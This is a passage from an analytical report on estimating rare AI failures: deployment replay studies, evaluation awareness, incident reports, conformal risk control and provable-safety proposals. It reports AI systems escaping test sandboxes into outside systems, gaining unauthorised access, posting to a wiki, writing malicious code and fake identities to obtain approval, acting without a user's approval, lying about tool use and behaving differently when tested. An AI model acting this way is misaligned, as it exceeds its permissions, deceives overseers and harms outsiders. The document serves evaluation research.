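The forecasts and estimates in the last three sections cover failures too rare for direct sampling to detect because they add assumptions to the data. One assumption concerns the distribution of inputs. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Wu and Hilton assume that someone can write the distribution down. An elicitation probability for one fixed query doesn't need an assumption about the distribution, but any conclusion about a deployment does. Kaur found that the prompts in two common safety benchmarks were about three times as similar to one another as to real user queries. That comparison covered ordinary use, so it doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks. Developers can check forecasts against production traffic, as the next section describes, but only after release.

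Estimating the rate of rare harms also requires a very reliable judge of harm. If a model gives one harmful answer in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the estimate will be about 1,000 times too high, and almost every flagged answer will be a false alarm. Missing a random tenth of harmful answers lowers the estimate by only a tenth, but systematic misses can remove a whole kind of harm from it. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that its judge doesn't recognise. Wu and Hilton avoid the problem by checking for a single token, but they acknowledge that the behaviour people worry about usually takes many tokens or a series of actions.

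Finally, the tail has to be regular enough that the events an evaluator can observe are a guide to the rarer ones she can't. Importance sampling similarly requires the proposal distribution to cover every important way of failing. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a trigger phrase that makes a model misbehave every time, while all other queries have low elicitation probabilities that vary smoothly. A sample of 900 queries has a 99% chance of containing no trigger. Its ten highest scores will probably lie close to a straight line and support a reassuring forecast, but a deployment of 90,000 queries has a 59% chance of including the phrase at least once.

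## Estimating failures from real use

The forecasts in the previous section assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. For a developer who already runs a popular product, the queries people typed into the last version are a good source of test queries. Testing a new model on them helps with premise 2, because nobody has to guess what users will ask. It also helps with premise 5, because multiplying the failure rate on ordinary traffic by the amount of traffic gives the expected number of failures.

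### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

OpenAI calls its version of this idea Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
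3. Run an automated audit that searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another model grade every reply for each known kind. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output.

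The researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcome only for GPT-5.4, so the results for earlier models are retrospective. They registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered a revised set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the usage data. The GPT-5.4 results below use the revised set.

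### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Among the disallowed content that both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's standard test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so for 7 (54%). The methods differed on five of the 13, and the simulation was right on all five. But three of those concerned extremism, where no model had answered the standard prompts unsafely, so the standard test gave no direction. Across all 27 changes, including the smaller ones, the simulation was right 20 times and the standard test 16.

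The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in bad replies per 100,000. "Calculator hacking" means using the browser tool as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
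| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts are impressive, since assuming that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools as often as GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of three. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error across all the models of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The worst errors are much larger, and the forecast in the last row is wrong by a factor of 21.

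The simulation did less well against the assumption that rates won't change than against the standard test. For GPT-5.4, it beat that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes probably matter most, but a developer learns which rates have changed only after the release. Before then, she can't easily tell whether a predicted change is real or an error in the simulation.

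The calculator forecast also shows how a valid bound can mislead. The sample from GPT-5.2 had about 200,000 conversations, so a forecast of 1.7 in 100,000 means the simulation produced three or four cases. The exact binomial bound for that count is below 5 in 100,000 at 95% confidence, yet the real rate was 35 in 100,000. The bound was correct for the simulated replies, but ChatGPT's replies came from a somewhat different system.

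Williams and colleagues found the source of the errors by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the conversations were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. This difference explained most of the largest errors. If the simulation had reproduced the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation used different software from the live product to generate replies, which they have since fixed. Shifts in what users asked mattered less, so premise 2 held fairly well from one of these models to the next.

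Even an accurate estimate of a failure rate may not hold over time. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it did between that model and its successor, although OpenAI was also updating its instructions to the models during that time.

### Failures that a replay misses

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service that handles a billion messages would produce about 5,000 failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million would probably miss. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, as in the importance sampling described in the previous section.

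Finding a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has listed takes more than one case. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit detects any new kind that appears at least ten times. In 700,000 conversations, a kind with a rate of 2.9 in 100,000 would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found nothing new, which suggests that no unlisted kind was more common than 2.9 in 100,000. But there is little evidence that the audit is this sensitive. In hindsight, it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was fairly common.

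A replay also keeps the user's messages unchanged. The new model writes one reply to a conversation someone had with the old model, so the simulation can't show how the user would have answered. If people trust a more capable model more and start asking it about their medication, the old conversations will contain too few of those questions. If a release adds a new ability, such as sending email, the old conversations may contain no requests for it, and reweighting them can't make up for that. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

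The sample also leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files, users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and Temporary Chats, which people might well choose for sensitive subjects. Evaluators outside the company can't access the remaining conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried substituting 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

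Agents are harder to replay, because they read files, run programs and change records. A developer can't run an unreleased agent on live systems to find out whether it would damage them. OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. In a trial based on 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, a judge model compared pairs of real and simulated sessions and mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, about the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour roughly matched those in real use.

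That is strong evidence for coding inside one company, but other firms simulate less. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents before release. Batches of 100 simulated conversations ran in under ten minutes and caught failed tool calls, but tools that change records returned made-up responses. The tests therefore show whether an agent tries to make the wrong change, but the bank needs live monitoring to learn how that change would affect other systems.

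### Models that recognise tests

A model that behaves well only when it detects a test is following the rule "behave well while E holds" from the section on shift. Replaying real conversations partly addresses this problem because they don't look like tests.

To check this, Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations as evaluations, along with 5.1% of the replayed ones and at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of standard evaluation. It relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations it misclassified came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

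A model that can detect a test might not use that information, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for passages about oversight, such as what a grader might want. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 62–76% of alignment tests. Replayed conversations were close to real ones on this measure too.

Models seem to be recognising tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. The post objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is serious because, without such an estimate, the rate of misbehaviour in the audited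 situations could be up to 43 percentage points higher than the audit found. It could also be no higher, since a model may notice a test and make a choice it would have made anyway.

Anthropic concedes in its risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Replaying real conversations can't fully solve this, because the situations that worry people most, such as an agent with a chance to disable its own monitoring, hardly ever occur in ordinary traffic. Evaluators have to invent these situations, which are the kind that models recognise as tests.

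### Failures late in a conversation

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* in August 2025, after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. The post doesn't attribute any particular outcome to ChatGPT, but it acknowledges that the safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. For example, a model might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safety training.

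Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users, or 150,000 people in every 100 million, have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. A random test of 10,000 messages would include about five such messages, and mishandling all five would add only 0.05 percentage points to a model's overall error rate.

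The small rates in the replay study also look larger when only messages from people at risk are counted. While GPT-5 was in use, its reasoning version gave unsafe help with self-harm in 5.6 of every 100,000 replies. If 50 in every 100,000 messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, and all the unsafe replies answered such messages, then about one in nine of those messages got an unsafe reply. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different graders and partly different traffic. But the rate of unsafe replies to people at risk is a much better measure of harm than the rate across all replies.

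A test of single exchanges misses late failures. One reason is that the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of replies. Another is the weakening that OpenAI describes. Suppose each reply has a 0.1% chance of failing for the first 20 replies and a 1% chance for the next 80. The conversation then has a 56% chance of at least one failure, compared with 9.5% if the chance per reply had stayed at 0.1%. A test of opening messages would measure 0.1% in both cases.

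The third reason is that the right answer may depend on earlier messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that a request can look ordinary on its own but mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. A test that contains only the last message would score a helpful answer as correct even when the earlier messages make it wrong.

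Researchers knew about this gap well before these disclosures. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) cites reviews that found most safety evaluations scored single responses. Evaluations with several turns often assumed a malicious user rather than a person in crisis.

By October 2025, OpenAI had built a test from long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail on them, and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. It also reported that, in real use, replies about suicide and self-harm that didn't fully meet its standards had fallen by 65%. Such figures depend on who judges the replies, and clinicians who rated the same replies agreed only 71–77% of the time, so a difference of a few points between models may not mean much.

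In May 2026 OpenAI announced further changes. It had trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up over a conversation, and had added "safety summaries", short notes that carry relevant facts into later conversations for a limited time. OpenAI says safe responses improved by 50% in long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. The post doesn't include the starting rates. If 50% is a rise in the share of safe responses, whether relative or in percentage points, that share was at most two thirds before the change. OpenAI designed these cases to be hard, so the figures don't describe ordinary use, where the improvement may be smaller.

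The replay method covers long conversations better than a test of opening messages does. It samples messages, so a conversation with 100 user messages is 100 times as likely to supply one as a conversation with a single message, and the new model receives everything that came before the sampled message. However, the old model wrote the earlier replies. If the new model would have made a mistake in the fifth reply and worse ones after it, a replay that starts at the fiftieth won't show this.

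Simulated users can fill part of this gap. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be. It says that when Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", the company means that the model did better on a set of tests somebody built. Business Standard reports that Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and respond to the model under test, then failing the whole conversation if any reply is inappropriate. One of Anthropic's examples is a user who presents a romance scam, step by step, as help for a widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner.

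A scoring rule that passes a conversation only if every reply is safe is closer to what matters to a user, but readers can't compare its results with rates per reply. If each reply independently has a 99% chance of being safe, a model would pass about 95% of five-reply conversations and 82% of twenty-reply ones.

Anthropic also criticises using refusal rates to measure safety. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company's view that declining to engage with a user in crisis is itself a failure. A model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect score on refusals but leave the people in OpenAI's 0.15% without help. Premise 3 fails here in the same way as it did with the sepsis alerts. The company wants developers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, check AI graders against human experts and report statistical uncertainty.

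These recommendations are sensible, but a simulated user is still a guess about how real users behave. In separate guidance for its wellbeing research grants, Anthropic calls simulated users useful but imperfect and asks researchers to check them against real usage where possible. Most outside researchers usually can't do this because the AI companies hold the conversations.

### Incident reports

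The other evidence from real use is reports that something went wrong. One report is enough to refute a claim that a system never does something, and it can show how much harm a failure causes, which is C in the formula for expected harm. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This incident showed more clearly than any average score could have that a test can itself harm outsiders.

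Readers can't estimate a failure rate from an incident report unless it also includes the number of runs. Suppose a developer reports three incidents. At 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most about 0.8% if they came from 1,000 runs, but at most about 8 in 10 million if they came from 10 million runs.

The count of incidents is also uncertain, because it includes a failure only if somebody notices it and then decides to publish it. Anthropic searched its old test records only after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the search found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems.

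Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had written to outside websites, which the company had not told the public. The researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. This case could be counted as one incident or as 17,000, depending on the unit. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company then promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour. Fortune (2026) notes that no US law requires companies to disclose such incidents. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to regulators within 15 days, and the most severe within two days.

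Incident counts are especially unreliable for comparing companies, because a company that publishes more can appear to have more failures. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the AI evaluation group METR, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's published model reports and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's count may be seven times higher only because it published more, so these counts can't be treated as rates of misbehaviour. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

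Counting the runs makes it possible to estimate a failure rate for the situation tested. The news agency AAP reports that Britain's AI Security Institute ran one challenge for AI agents 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions, spread over 10 runs. In the worst case, an agent wrote malicious code and created fake identities to get a person to approve it. The institute found no real-world harm. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8% of runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%. The interval has to be based on runs rather than actions because several actions in one run are not independent. The estimate applies to that challenge and is weak evidence of how often an agent would act this way in other tasks, such as booking a holiday.

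Incidents are most useful to an evaluator as a guide to what to test next. In August 2026, Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for a user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and couldn't undo it. The harm was small, but the same behaviour in a hospital's appointment system could make a patient miss an operation. A developer can use the report to test the assistant on full classes and clinics, and can find the exposure (how often real users meet a full list) from booking records.

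## Guarantees stated in terms of harm

The methods in the last two sections estimate how often a system fails, but not how much harm its failures cause. Some researchers instead try to prove a limit on harm. Statisticians adjust how cautious a system is until its losses on past cases are low enough to guarantee a low average loss on the next one. Others try to prove that a system's actions are safe according to a mathematical model of the world.

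### Conformal prediction and risk control

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a range that contains the truth with a chosen probability. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor who wants to tell a patient how far a treatment will lower her blood pressure. Suppose the hospital has a trained model and 999 calibration patients whose outcomes are known and whose data were not used in training. The hospital sorts the model's errors on these patients by size and takes the 950th smallest. If that error is 8 mmHg, the doctor adds 8 mmHg on either side of each new prediction.

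The method assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 999 patients and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Under this assumption, the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it is among the 950 smallest with probability 95%. This holds for any model, though an inaccurate one produces wide ranges.

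In *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the idea to other losses. The system needs a setting that makes it more or less cautious, and more caution must never increase the loss. If B is the largest possible loss and α the target, the developer picks the least cautious setting for which

(sum of the n calibration losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. A developer who could see all n + 1 losses, including the new one, would pick the least cautious setting whose average loss is at most α. Since the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its expected loss would also be at most α. The real developer can't see the new loss, so the rule counts it as B, the largest possible loss. Her setting is therefore at least as cautious, and extra caution can't increase the loss.

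Suppose a triage model sends every patient who scores above a cut-off to a doctor, and the hospital wants to miss at most 5% of urgent patients. It takes 999 past urgent cases and counts a loss of 1 for each miss. The rule requires (misses + 1)/1,000 to be at most 0.05, so the hospital lowers the cut-off until the model misses no more than 49 of these cases, which gives a calibration loss of about 0.049.

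*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that the 5% is an average over calibration samples as well as patients. If many hospitals followed this procedure, nearly half would have a true miss rate above 5%, and about one in 20 would have a rate above 6.2%. A hospital that wants confidence in its own cut-off needs a bound with a δ, like those in the first section.

The rule is much harder to satisfy when the loss measures harm. Suppose one mistake can do up to 100 units of harm, so B = 100, and the target is still 0.05. With 999 cases, the B term adds 100/1,000 = 0.1 to the left-hand side, which is twice the target, so no cut-off passes, even one that did no harm to any calibration patient. A cut-off needs at least 1,999 cases to pass, and with exactly 1,999 their total loss must be zero. With 9,999 cases, the losses can add up to 400, an average of about 0.04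 per case.

In general, the developer needs at least B/α − 1 cases, where B is the harm of the worst outcome and α is the average harm she is willing to accept. If B is a million times α, she needs about a million cases. As with the rule of three, ruling out severe and rare harms by sampling takes many cases. The method doesn't apply if harm has no upper limit.

Many real measures of harm also violate the condition that more caution never increases the loss. Sending more patients to a doctor prevents missed cases but makes everyone wait longer, so total harm may fall at first and then rise. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. If losses vary erratically between settings, one setting will look safe on the calibration data by luck. The developer can repair the guarantee by replacing each loss with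 the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this is useful only if the original loss nearly satisfies the condition.

Recent theory relaxes the assumption that the loss is monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on stability, which means roughly that leaving out one case hardly changes the loss at the chosen setting. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives guarantees when there are enough calibration cases relative to the number of settings. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) improves on any valid rule for choosing the setting, but still assumes exchangeability.

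### Why the guarantee cannot cover every individual

Barber and colleagues point out that ranges with a 95% guarantee for the average patient can still be wrong for every patient under 25. People would prefer a guarantee that holds for each individual, whatever her age and history. But a method that guarantees this without assumptions about the distribution must give ranges of infinite expected length for almost every patient whose exact measurements have zero probability of recurring. No calibration patient matches her exactly, and the calibration patients' outcomes put no limit on hers unless we assume that similar patients respond similarly.

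Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to meet it is to use ranges that are wrong for only 0.5% of all patients, because these are wrong for at most 5% of any such group. But 99.5% ranges can be very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better without assumptions about the data.

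Useful guarantees are possible for a restricted collection of groups, such as patients whose features are within some distance of the current patient's. Someone then has to choose the groups, which raises the difficulties described in the section on averages. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reviews other compromises, including one that assumes the model's errors follow a mixture distribution.

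### Language models and changing data

A language model can use the same idea to decide when to stay silent. It answers only if a confidence score is above a threshold, and the developer sets the threshold so that the error rate among the answers stays below a target. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out how much silence this takes. Let μ be the error rate if the model answered everything and α the target. If it answers a share p of questions, its total error is at most αp from those it answers and 1 − p from the rest, so μ ≤ αp + (1 − p). The model must therefore decline at least

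(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the questions. A 72-billion-parameter model that extracted names from news text had an error rate of 24%. With a target of 10%, it must decline at least 15.6% of the texts, however good its confidence score. A 3-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 42% must decline at least 35.6%.

In practice, even the best method certified only 80 of 716 combinations of model, data set, score and target, with targets of 20% or stricter. The models had at most 72 billion parameters, and a more accurate model would pass more often. Developers also have to consider what happens when a model declines to answer. Declining may be harmless in a trivia game, but a triage system that declines a sixth of its patients needs staff to see them.

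The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which fails when the data change. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one data set and applied them to another where the model's basic error rate exceeded the target. The answers missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each answer didn't help there, though it cut violations from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually. (As printed, the adjustment rule lowers the threshold after too many errors, which would make the model answer more often, so either the formula or the experiment needs checking.)

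*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the guarantee to data that aren't exchangeable, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* handles distribution shift by importance weighting. As with ordinary reweighting, developers rarely know the right weights.

An agent that sends email fills in a message and a recipient. A wrong recipient can do far more damage than an error in the message, but an overall error rate can hide such mistakes. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) therefore gives each kind of field its own threshold and risk limit. In tests with six language models, this method stayed within the separate limits more consistently than the alternatives. But it pools the rarest fields because they have too little data to handle separately, and these could include dangerous ones, such as password fields.

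For longer texts, conformal methods split an answer into claims and delete the doubtful ones. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that what remains may be of little use, and that asking a language model to repair it can introduce new false claims. The paper proposes changing the model's probabilities for whole answers so that reliable ones become more likely.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

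Conformal methods estimate loss from past cases, so they can't cover a kind of harm that has never occurred. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers instead derive safety from a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then either proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right.

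One proposed example is an AI system that translates programs from C to Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to lack certain security flaws. The world model covers only the possible inputs and what an attacker can do. Another example is a medical diagnosis agent. Its specification requires precise diagnoses and effective treatment, and its world model includes human physiology and disease. The first is a demanding software project, while the second would require expressing much of medicine mathematically.

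Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide. The lowest grade of world model is no model at all, with assumptions hidden in the training data. Formal abstractions of the laws of physics are near the top, and the highest grade needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. The highest grade of specification encodes everything people might want in every context. Ordinary tests are near the bottom of the verifier scale, which runs from 0 to 10, and only grades 8 to 10 give strong guarantees.

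A proof is only as reliable as the world model behind it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that the verifier has proved safe is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error probability of one in a million per step, a plan of 1,000 steps has at least a 99.9% chance of being safe. With an error probability of one in 1,000, that guaranteed minimum falls to 37%. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong, and having a backup system that can take over safely.

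### Bounding harm when the true theory is unknown

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to limit the probability of harm when a developer has several theories of the world and does not know which is right. For example, an AI system might propose a drug for a patient when three theories fit her records to different degrees.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
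|---|---|---|
| The drug is safe for her | 90% | 0.1% |
| She has a mild allergy | 8% | 5% |
| It reacts with another drug she takes | 2% | 60% |

Averaging over the theories gives a 1.7% chance of harm. If the third theory is true, the chance is about 35 times higher. Using the theory that gives the highest chance avoids underestimates, but somebody can nearly always think of a theory under which an action is disastrous.

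Bengio and colleagues take the worst theory that is still plausible. They rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction a of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. With a = 5%, the allergy theory stays because 8% is more than 5% of 98%, but the drug reaction drops out because 2% is less than 5% of 100%. The limit on harm is then 5%. With a = 1%, the drug reaction stays too, and the limit rises to 60%.

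They prove that if a is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never drops out, however much data arrives. The highest chance of harm that any remaining theory gives for an action is then a valid upper bound on that action's true chance of harm. Unlike the bounds in earlier sections, this one doesn't need independent data or an unchanging distribution. For independent data, they also prove that the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm eventually gives a valid upper bound, but not how much data that takes.

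The prior matters more here than in a PAC-Bayes bound, where a bad prior only loosens the result. If the true theory has a prior probability of zero, the guarantee fails. If its prior is one in a million, 95% confidence requires *a* to be below 5 in 100 million, so the system has to consider theories that the data have made extremely unlikely. Many harmless actions will look dangerous under at least one of those theories.

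The experiment shows this trade-off between safety and reward. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 turns, and the game ended in an "explosion" if a reward exceeded a threshold. There were 1,024 equally likely theories of the rewards, so 95% confidence would require the parameter *a* to be below about 0.005%. When *a* was close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and the agent earned little reward. Explosions were frequent when *a* was close to 1, because the safeguard rejected few actions. At intermediate values, it did about as well as simple averaging.

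Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the total risk, since a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Even a safeguard that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted any action with a risk below 10%.

Bengio and colleagues list six open problems, including excessive caution and the amount of computation needed to calculate the probabilities. Another is that a neural network would have to estimate the bound, and an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. They also consider two theories, one that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when somebody records it. Both fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate, so a cautious system keeps both and can therefore treat tampering with the records as harmful.

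### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

This kind of safeguard needs a predictor that reports its probabilities honestly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training one that has no incentive to misreport them. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the predictor learns to explain what people say rather than imitate it. Training rewards it only for matching the probabilities that the data support, regardless of what happens when people use its answers. A safeguard then withholds any answer that the predictor estimates would raise the probability of a specified harm too much.

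Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The main theorem limits the probability of this to

C × R

Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

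The proof takes a few lines, but showing that C and R are small is hard. The paper acknowledges that nobody can compute either number in practice. It argues that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. To damage the mental health of 100 users over 100 conversation turns each, a predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 replies as safe. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10^−20,000.

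The theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent, which would be a bad assumption. A predictor that wrongly treats flattery as harmless could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. In the experiments on insecure code described earlier, narrow training changed a model's answers on many unrelated subjects at once, so coordinated errors aren't necessarily rare. Researchers can refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but failing to find any doesn't prove the claim.

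Bengio and colleagues are frank about what they don't establish. The theorem doesn't cover:

- misuse by people, or attacks through malicious queries
- honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power
- agents built on top of the predictor, or several predictors interacting
- a prior or data set that somebody has designed to steer the predictor towards harm

These guarantees don't establish whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers. They also depend on the assumptions that many individually acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable risk, and that withholding an answer is safe, which is often untrue in an emergency department.

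### Does the difficulty only move?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that Guaranteed Safe AI hasn't solved the problem of showing that a system is safe, because "you've just moved it around a bit". The developer now has to show that her world model is accurate and her verification sound. He would rather she listed the dangers directly and asked why each would or wouldn't arise.

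The objection also applies to the specification. A proof that a spacecraft's software meets its specification doesn't cover a faulty transistor or an unexpected gust of wind that the specification leaves out. For a chatbot, the specification would have to cover what a reader does with the answer. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that a measurable substitute may stop tracking harm once a system optimises for the substitute.

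Proponents of guarantees based on world models have three replies to the objection that the world is too hard to model accurately. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less certain model gives a weaker guarantee. It can represent people by a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must then prove safety for each one. Second, an AI system that can reliably carry out a dangerous plan must be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. Third, every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can check them.

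The third reply is the most persuasive. The second doesn't prove enough, because an attacker has to predict the results of only one plan, while a guarantee has to cover every relevant effect of every permitted action. An AI system's ability to predict the world also doesn't give people a model they can inspect.

Defenders add that engineers already get strong guarantees from simplified models. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that let them predict a circuit's behaviour without simulating every atom. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory has since helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that models improve safety. But a low failure rate doesn't prove that a particular bridge will stand, and an AI system, unlike a bridge, might search for gaps in the model used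 to guarantee its safety.

Part of the disagreement is about which guarantee is being proposed. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove that each sequence is safe for humans, which he considers wildly beyond current science. It would be much simpler to prove that a machine makes only sequences on an approved list, leaving human experts responsible for what is on the list. This guarantee would still be valuable, since it would stop an AI system from ordering a known pathogen.

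His other technical objection is that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify. Developers can avoid this problem by verifying each output instead. If a system supplies a program with a proof that the program meets its specification, a small checker can accept or reject the proof without examining the model. AI systems have become much better at writing such proofs since 2024. This makes the verifier the most promising of the three parts, but it does little to show that a world model is accurate.

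### Can anyone calculate a limit on mistakes?

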